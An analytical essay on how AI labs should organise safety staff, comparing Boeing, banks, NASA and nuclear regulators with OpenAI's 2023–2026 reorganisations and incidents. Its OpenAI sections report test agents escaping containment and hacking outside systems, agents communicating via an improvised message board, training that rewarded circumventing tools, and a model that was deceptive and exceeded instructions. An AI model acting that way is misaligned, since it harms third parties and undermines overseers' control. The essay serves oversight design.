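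Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software. CBS News reported that if regulators had required pilots to train in a simulator, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said that people at Boeing had agreed in 2013 not to talk about MCAS outside the company.

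Some of Boeing's representatives had information that could have helped the FAA but didn't share it. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company but not with the FAA, and that Boeing failed to make adequate design changes. Embedding put someone close enough to the design to notice a problem, but it failed when that person needed to report it outside Boeing.

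In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, cited the survey in a letter to colleagues. People who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, and a survey can't show how often anyone gave in. But a company with these results can't assume that problems will reach the regulator.

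Government employment didn't solve the problem at the FAA either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", which the committee called "regulatory capture". The experts themselves seem to have stayed independent. A lab could make the same mistake by protecting its testers' independence but leaving the final decision with an executive who needs the product to launch.

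Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules. That is compatible with most of the committee's findings, since it argued that rules that allowed such an aircraft to fly must be flawed. The committee also blamed poor technical assumptions, including about how quickly pilots would respond, and independent representatives might have made the same assumptions.

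Staying independent may not be enough. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, had no delegated role. In June 2018, he warned the head of the 737 program that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures, and recommended temporarily shutting down the production line. It took more than five weeks to arrange a meeting. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, the program head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early. The committee did not show that factory conditions caused either crash. Still, Pierson had the right experience and said exactly what he thought, but the person who could stop the line was also responsible for its output.

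### What Boeing's reorganization left unchanged

In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of its delegated unit from its design engineers and business units. A year later, it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person unit members could take concerns to. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in 2024, contains the findings of an expert panel that Congress required. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews.

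The panel found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. Retaliation was still possible, especially through salaries and the rankings that help decide who is furloughed. Some interviewees, including unit members, also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up. The interviewees may have been guarded, since some mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

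The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Acceptance doesn't show that the recommendations worked, and the panel relied on interviews and documents because it had no comparable company to measure Boeing against. But the panel identified a weakness that a lab could easily overlook, which is that a company can reorganize and still let the people a checker reviews influence her pay.

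This could happen at Harrow even though Dana reports to the head of safety. He doesn't see her work every day, so at the end of the year he asks the product lead how she is doing. If the product lead calls her "difficult to work with" and her raise shrinks, the product team has influenced her pay. Harrow could instead ask the product lead only for facts, such as whether she missed a deadline, and judge the quality of her work from repeat checks.

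OpenAI moved in roughly the opposite direction from Boeing when it put its safety teams under its chief research officer in July 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's safety staff don't act for a regulator. That is also a reason to worry more, since the law doesn't require them to be independent of OpenAI.

### Risk officers and losses at American banks

If independent checkers make a difference, companies with stronger ones should get into less trouble. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on 72 large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength and independence of a company's risk management using six facts:

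- whether it had a chief risk officer for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among its five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The researchers combined these facts using principal component analysis, which sets the weight of each fact from patterns in the data, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves.

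The main outcome was tail risk, the risk of very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured it as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the typical company. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For the typical company, that would mean an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

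These differences are useful but not enormous, and it is hard to know what caused them. A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and give its risk officer a high rank, in which case the officer's rank didn't prevent the losses. But a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a powerful risk officer to control them, which would make risk officers look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hit hardest by Russia's 1998 financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk management afterward more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's culture is fairly fixed and affects both its risks and its controls. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, to remove the effect of any lasting culture, the link between risk management and tail risk remained.

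A bank's culture can also change, so Ellul and Yerramilli tried one more method. They predicted each company's later score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their controls after 1998, and found that higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. But this method works only if the behavior of similar-sized companies had no other connection with a bank's later losses, and companies of the same size may share customers, regulators and fashions. Ellul and Yerramilli say it is very difficult to separate the effect of stronger controls from that of changing attitudes to risk.

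A bigger limitation for AI labs is that the score doesn't measure whether risk staff on the trading floor stayed independent. It measures the status of the top risk officer and the attention of the board. When the researchers split the score in two, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis seemed to be associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, and less with the risk officer's relative pay. A lab that gives its head of safety a grand title may therefore gain little if its directors rarely meet or don't understand safety.

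### Why the Columbia board wanted separate money

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after liftoff and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers on the ground wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but shuttle managers did not obtain them. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

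The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) describes how foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had treated O-ring damage before Challenger. The managers who judged whether a foam strike was serious also had to meet a demanding schedule. NASA's leaders wanted an important section of the International Space Station in orbit by February 2004, and a long investigation of the foam could have delayed it.

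NASA had a central safety office by then, but the safety staff who worked on the shuttle depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding and lacked the means to do enough analysis of their own. The board thought that cost and schedule pressures could easily influence safety decisions in these conditions, even if nobody intended them to. A program can weaken its safety staff by paying for fewer checks, even if it never punishes anyone for raising concerns.

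The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and separately verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

Who can waive a standard matters because a manager with that power can use it to protect the schedule. Suppose Harrow requires its agent to ask before deleting a customer's files, and the product lead wants an exception for a launch on Friday. If the product lead can grant the exception, they will probably do so whenever the rule becomes too burdensome. If only the central safety office can grant it, the product lead can still argue for an exception, postpone the launch or remove the delete function,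 but can't lower the standard alone.

The power to define an anomaly would have a similar effect, because a team about to launch could no longer decide alone what counts as a known bug.

The Columbia board based this recommendation on one accident and on organizations it admired, including the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. It didn't compare similar programs with and without independent technical authorities. Independence alone wouldn't have revealed the hole in the wing, but a technical authority with its own money could have pressed for the pictures without asking the people whose schedule was at risk.

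### What independence costs in knowledge

Supporters of embedding reply, with good reason, that independent people often don't know enough. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers partly because they understood the aircraft better than its own staff could. DeFazio said that Boeing gave the FAA a huge amount of data but never highlighted MCAS as new. Someone who had worked on the flight controls wouldn't have needed Boeing to highlight it. The FAA's distance from the work made it more dependent on Boeing, because Boeing decided what to point out.

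Learning a system also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may need longer assignments in complex fields, such as finance, where they first have to learn a client's books. If Dana needs four months to understand the coding agent, Harrow gets eight months of informed work from a one-year posting and 32 from a three-year posting. She spends a smaller share of the longer posting learning the system, but has two more years to start thinking like her teammates.

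Fast change may favor shorter postings, because detailed knowledge of last year's model quickly becomes less useful and a lab loses less by moving somebody. But Dana also knows which engineer wrote the grading program, why the team abandoned an earlier safeguard and whose reassurances to distrust. That knowledge stays useful for longer, and her successor would have to learn it from scratch.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

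The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to combine local knowledge with outside control by placing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Usually at least two work full time at each site, where they can walk around the plant, watch repairs and read its records. The commission employs them, and their managers work in its regional offices. It normally reassigns them within seven years to limit how close they become to the plant's staff.

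Like Dana, the inspectors work inside the company, but they report to someone outside it. They can see things a visiting auditor would miss, and an angry plant manager can't cut their salary. OpenAI's new outside assessors have a similar separation of pay, but much narrower access.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a large hole through the thick steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner layer of stainless steel to contain the pressure. Workers found the hole in March 2002, after years of damage. In its own review, the commission criticized how it had handled warning signs, including experience from other plants. Being at the site wasn't enough for inspectors to connect the plant's leaks and deposits with what was known about corrosion elsewhere. This case doesn't show that the inspectors were captured,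 or that more distant inspectors would have done better.

There is little good evidence on rotation itself. In Gujarat, false audit reports were common even though auditors were already limited to three years at the same factory. Each new auditor still needed the factory's business. Rotating staff can interrupt friendships, but it won't do much to reduce the influence of pay if the next person faces the same incentives.

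A team that knows Dana will leave in March can put off answering her until she has gone. If the best-paid jobs at Harrow are in its product teams and Dana hopes to get one, she also has a reason to be agreeable to those teams, whoever pays her now. Harrow could reduce this temptation by offering senior safety jobs that pay as well, and by making her wait before joining a team she has checked.

Harrow could rotate some reviews instead of moving specialists between teams. Dana could stay with the coding-agent team for three years but swap a few reviews each month with a specialist from another team. Each would bring a fresh perspective and have fewer friendships at stake, and neither would have to learn a whole new product. A fixed overlap between outgoing and incoming specialists would also help, although a lab in a hurry may think it wasteful to have two people in one job.

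### Whether the seat or the reporting line does more damage

The reporting line probably harms independence more than closeness does, if it includes everything that affects a checker's pay, budget and prospects. In Gujarat, the researchers eliminated most false reports without changing how often auditors visited. At Boeing, the panel's remaining concern in 2024 was salaries and furloughs, after the company had separated the unit's administration. Neither case suggests that distance alone would have kept checkers honest.

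The case against close seating is weaker, partly because researchers have measured its effects less. Friendship and shared assumptions may well do serious harm over several years, especially in a team that believes strongly in its product. But safety staff who sit far away certainly lose early knowledge, and nobody has measured the benefit of the distance. If Harrow could change only one thing, it should leave Dana's desk where it is and make sure that the product team has no influence over her pay.

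The answer could be different at a lab where almost everyone owns shares. A central manager can protect Dana's raise from the product lead, but if most of her wealth depends on the lab's success, she still has a financial reason to hope the launch goes ahead. The same is true of a reviewer on a central board.

Harrow could measure the effect of seating with a method like the one used in Gujarat, where some auditors worked under two systems at once. Harrow would give Dana a random selection of other teams' cases alongside her own team's, and have someone recheck both sets without knowing which was which. If the rechecks overturned her favorable results more often on her own team's cases, closeness would be affecting her judgment. With only 20 cases in each set, four overturned results against one could easily be chance, so Harrow would have to combine the results of several specialists before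 changing where anyone sits.

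## Does structure hold when leadership is under pressure? OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

Harrow can stop the product team from influencing Dana's pay, but its chief executive can still close the safety office she reports to. It is easier to see whether structure matters apart from leaders' support when leaders have a reason to ignore it. OpenAI's leaders have had such reasons several times since 2023, and reporters and current and former staff have described those episodes in unusual detail.

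### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal control of the company, including the power to dismiss its chief executive. On November 17 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, according to *End of an Era*, an October 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

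The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal, concluded that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That contradicts the common account that safety lost to money. But safety did play some part in the dispute, as Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

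The board had a legal power that it couldn't use in practice, because most of the staff were ready to leave. That is only a mild warning for any central board, because staff would probably accept a delayed release much more readily than the loss of their chief executive.

### Superalignment and its promised computers

OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team four months earlier, in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how to make AI systems safe even when they are much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test models, so this promise probably mattered more than the team's place on the organization chart.

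The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups and said it was integrating their work more deeply into its research. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

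OpenAI may have disappointed the team without strictly breaking its promise, which covered four years. Suppose Harrow has 1,000 chips and promises its safety researchers 200 of them within four years. It can turn down every request in the first year and still intend to keep its word. If it owns 5,000 chips by the fourth year, the 200 will be 4% of its chips, down from 20%.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public promise, but it still had to request computing power, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money before the Columbia accident. A lab that wants a separate safety team to last through a busy year should give it a budget with set dates and let the team decide how to spend it.

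Senior safety staff kept leaving after OpenAI moved the researchers into other groups. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in April 2025, reports that John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, who led safety, left that November. People change jobs for many reasons, and rival companies were recruiting hard, but a lab can lose its most experienced safety staff whether they work in a separate team or across other groups.

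### Two teams that gave advice

The AGI Readiness team needed far less computing power. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage and his team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for such systems. Their main resource was access to the executives and directors they advised.

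Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI split his team among other teams. A group of economists that had recently belonged to the team moved under the company's new chief economist. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted more independence, found the company's limits on publishing too tight, and felt he had already told executives and directors much of what they needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company.

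In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up, and that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. Obsolete quotes an observer who inferred that Brundage had given up on being heard, but Brundage didn't say that himself.

Some of his team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam was building to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI. The team had six or seven people when OpenAI closed it in February 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization and said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Achiam became chief futurist and planned to study how the world would change in response to AI. TNW reported that he had left by August. Any project from AGI Readiness would therefore have moved twice in about 16 months,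 and the interviews with ethics staff at technology companies suggest that people lose a lot in each move.

Neither AGI Readiness nor Mission Alignment had stop authority, so when OpenAI closed them it lost advice and possibly some awkward questions, but it did not lose a veto. Each of the three closures coincided with the team's leader resigning or changing jobs. Perhaps the leaders left because the company was neglecting their teams, or perhaps the company kept each team only while somebody prominent wanted to run it. Either way, the teams depended heavily on a few people. It would have helped if OpenAI had written down what each team had to deliver, and to whom, and had chosen a successor before each leader left.

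### Warnings before the July incident

So many things happened at OpenAI in 2026 that their order matters.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | Staff see test agents reaching the internet without permission |
| **June 27** | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| **July 10** | Wired reports that OpenAI is merging safety with research |
| **July** | Models under test reach Hugging Face's systems |
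| **End of July** | OpenAI disbands its Preparedness team, according to a report it disputes |
| **August 7** | OpenAI says Astra may have reached its top threshold for cyberattacks |
| **August 18** | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| **September 25–26** | OpenAI pauses frontier training again |
| **September 28** | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
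| **October 1** | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissal of three safety researchers |
| **October 23** | OpenAI says it has resumed frontier training |

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and several other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own report on how its staff had handled earlier warning signs. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month before, an internal team had noticed the same message board and seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

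People close to the work saw the problem first, as supporters of embedded staff would predict. The on-call staff also seem to have had the power to stop the test, since they considered doing so and decided against it. Local knowledge and apparent authority to stop the test were therefore not enough. One possible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, in which staff expect to see suspicious activity.

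A central board might have done better if it had received both observations and asked what they had in common, but it might also have accepted them as normal, as NASA's reviewers did with damaged O-rings. OpenAI's investigation also found that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting around tools that didn't work. A board would have struggled to spot this weakness, while a specialist checking the exercises before training would have had a better chance.

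Critics of OpenAI's leaders can't blame the July merger of safety and research for staff's failure to act on the two warnings, because both came before it. The company's choice of what to monitor may be partly to blame. Until August, it focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every run that used tools.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

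The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reorganized the team several times before 2026. It moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare. OpenAI said at the time that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group.

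In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had recruited from Anthropic in February to lead the team, now worked on the implications of self-improving AI. On August 18, a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article, but noted that OpenAI hadn't disputed the new division of work.

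Much of this dispute is about what counts as a team. OpenAI had already described a scattered arrangement in April 2025, so the change in July may have been smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests. Whether anyone still has the time to weigh all the catastrophic risks together matters more than the name, and the two sides' statements don't settle that question.

The first evidence came about a week after the reported break-up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, says the company concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required. So staff were still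 running the right tests after the reported break-up, and leaders acted on the results within days.

This is some of the better evidence that structure can matter, because OpenAI had written the threshold long before anyone knew how inconvenient it would be. The rule kept working even when the team responsible for it changed. But leaders can rewrite rules. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, was mostly pleased but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". It had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had tuned to perform better in certain risky fields.

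Central committees lose people too. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with several directors and five senior employees. By April 2025, only two of the five employees still had the same or similar jobs there. A committee can continue after members leave, but their replacements have to learn which assurances they accepted and why.

### Two pauses in training

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety. The company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release but continued other research and work on customer products. It therefore delayed future models but gave up little, if any, current revenue. Still, OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing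 power as what it monitors.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new rule about alerts. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On June 27, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but after August they were expected to pause if they were still unsure whether the alarm was false.

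OpenAI soon had to rely on its procedures when, on September 20, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff didn't stop the run by hand until two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed. They may have believed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which is a common danger of backups.

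The response was still a large improvement. About seven weeks passed between the first sightings in May and the breaches in July, whereas in September the model ran for less than three hours after the alert. Within a week, OpenAI had paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training instead.

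By October 23, OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The second pause lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the first.

Both pauses are evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always win, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI could have imposed a pause on unwilling leaders. By September, Altman had publicly called for slower AI development, and lawmakers were pressing labs to slow down. Hours before the second pause, the company disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. But President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI wasn't simply obeying the government.

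The staff may have had as much influence as any committee. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2023, employees had shown they could reverse a board decision by threatening to leave. This gave leaders a practical reason to take the petition seriously, though there is no way to tell how much it affected their decisions.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

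On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within authorized limits and reporting what it had done.

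Eleven weeks after the July merger made safety staff report to research, OpenAI stopped a release on safety grounds, and its head of safety publicly explained why. This is the best single piece of evidence against a pessimistic reading of OpenAI. Critics of the merger had expected safety staff to lose influence over releases, yet the company stopped this one the day before its annual developer event, while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

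It is harder to know how much credit the structure deserves, because the announcement would have been the same whether Jain advised against the release and executives readily agreed, or executives wanted to launch and couldn't. The first case would mainly show good judgment by leaders, while the second would show that the structure was strong enough to restrain them.

Stopping may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appeared to. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes the strong financial incentive to have the best model on the market, but also signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI was preparing to go public after a summer of incidents, and a deceptive new model could have done it more harm than a missed launch. OpenAI also kept the underlying model to build on, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Scrapping a release would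 be a much harder test if it set the company back a year.

Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor worked well because the new model was worse, but it would have worked less well if both had been equally bad. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently elsewhere. Still, a new model that only matched GPT-6 Astra would not necessarily be safe.

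Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it alone, because a rival may take advantage of the delay. OpenAI cannot answer that objection by reorganizing its safety teams.

In August, TNW had proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI did announce the September pause, but a newspaper was the first to report the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

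### Three dismissed researchers

Three days after that report, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that audited the July incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on agreements between labs to keep AI models monitorable. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

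OpenAI said "a thorough investigation found" that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't publish the details.

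Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person, with nothing in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni believed the company had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents with people at other organizations.

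Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The letter says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about concerns over monitoring Astra.

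An outsider can't tell which side is right. A lab has good reasons to guard information about its models and keep personnel matters private, and people who have lost their jobs have an understandable wish to describe their conduct favorably. Both sides may even be describing the same events, since the researchers say OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the July investigation. Korbak could have believed he was following the rules while his managers believed he had broken them.

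The dispute is unresolved, but it suggests that a reporting line through safety managers can protect a specialist from a product team without protecting him from the company. Korbak says he learned at a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. Balesni also lost his job, even though, according to the letter, he had coordinated his work with directors and top executives.

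Staff who deal with outside assessors are especially exposed because sharing information is part of their work. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would be an easy improvement whoever is right, because honest staff could rely on them and real violations would be easier to prove.

Even fair dismissals can discourage the remaining staff from raising concerns if they don't know what the offense was. An engineer who used to call METR with a half-formed worry may decide it's safer not to. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining which conduct it now forbids, without discussing the three individuals.

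METR was among the four outside assessors OpenAI announced in November, although with less access than Altman had promised. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR.

### Can a lab learn by trial and error?

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left the company that autumn. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes rise as models become more capable, citing OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", which implies that better people would not be enough to solve the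 problem.

The arithmetic supports him. If each of Harrow's training runs has a 1% chance of a serious escape and the lab does 50 runs a year, the chance of at least one escape is 39% in a year and 92% over five years. If Harrow halved the risk of each run before it started, the five-year chance would still be 71%.

OpenAI has long defended a version of trial and error that it calls "iterative deployment". This means releasing models gradually so that the company and the public can discover problems and adapt while the stakes are fairly low. In its statement about the September pause, OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other issues emerged. OpenAI and Robinson therefore seem to agree that more failures will come. Their main disagreement is over whether stopping after each one is good enough.

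That depends on whether a lab can survive its errors and learn from them. The July incident harmed other companies, but it also led OpenAI to monitor more of its work and isolate its test environments better. It would be hard to design protections as good without knowing how the old ones had failed. But the argument fails for a model whose first serious escape does permanent damage, and a lab may not know in advance which model that will be.

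The nuclear industry is a demanding model, though it has had failures, including Three Mile Island and the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. For a lab, the useful part of Robinson's comparison is proving that protections work before starting something dangerous. Embedded specialists could gather that proof and a central board could refuse to proceed without it, so his argument doesn't clearly favor either arrangement. But it requires leaders who will accept a late start when nothing has gone wrong, which is harder than accepting a pause after a publicized incident.

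### Incidents at other labs

Other companies had these problems too. Axios reported that in the weeks after the July incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into three organizations.

Anthropic has a different structure from OpenAI, with a Responsible Scaling Officer and a trust that helps choose its directors, while Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023. If companies organized so differently had similar failures within a short period, the main cause was probably something they shared. The most obvious candidate is that models' hacking skills improved faster than the companies' test environments. Structure could still have affected how soon each company noticed and what it did next.

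OpenAI's record is not enough to isolate the effect of structure from other factors. Between July 10 and August 18, the company merged safety with research, replaced its head of safety, reportedly rearranged its Preparedness work, dealt with a serious incident and rewrote its monitoring rules. Any of these could explain why staff stopped the September escape faster than the July one, and there is no comparison case in which OpenAI kept its old structure.

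Nearly all the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which chooses what to disclose, or from people who left in a dispute or with serious concerns. OpenAI published a good deal about its failures in 2026, so a lab that had the same failures but published less would look better run.

A fairer comparison would measure the same thing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, such as the time between first observing a dangerous behavior and deciding to stop it. It would also include cases in which safety staff wanted to stop and leaders wanted to continue. Those cases would show most clearly whether the structure itself affected decisions, but labs have the least reason to publish them.
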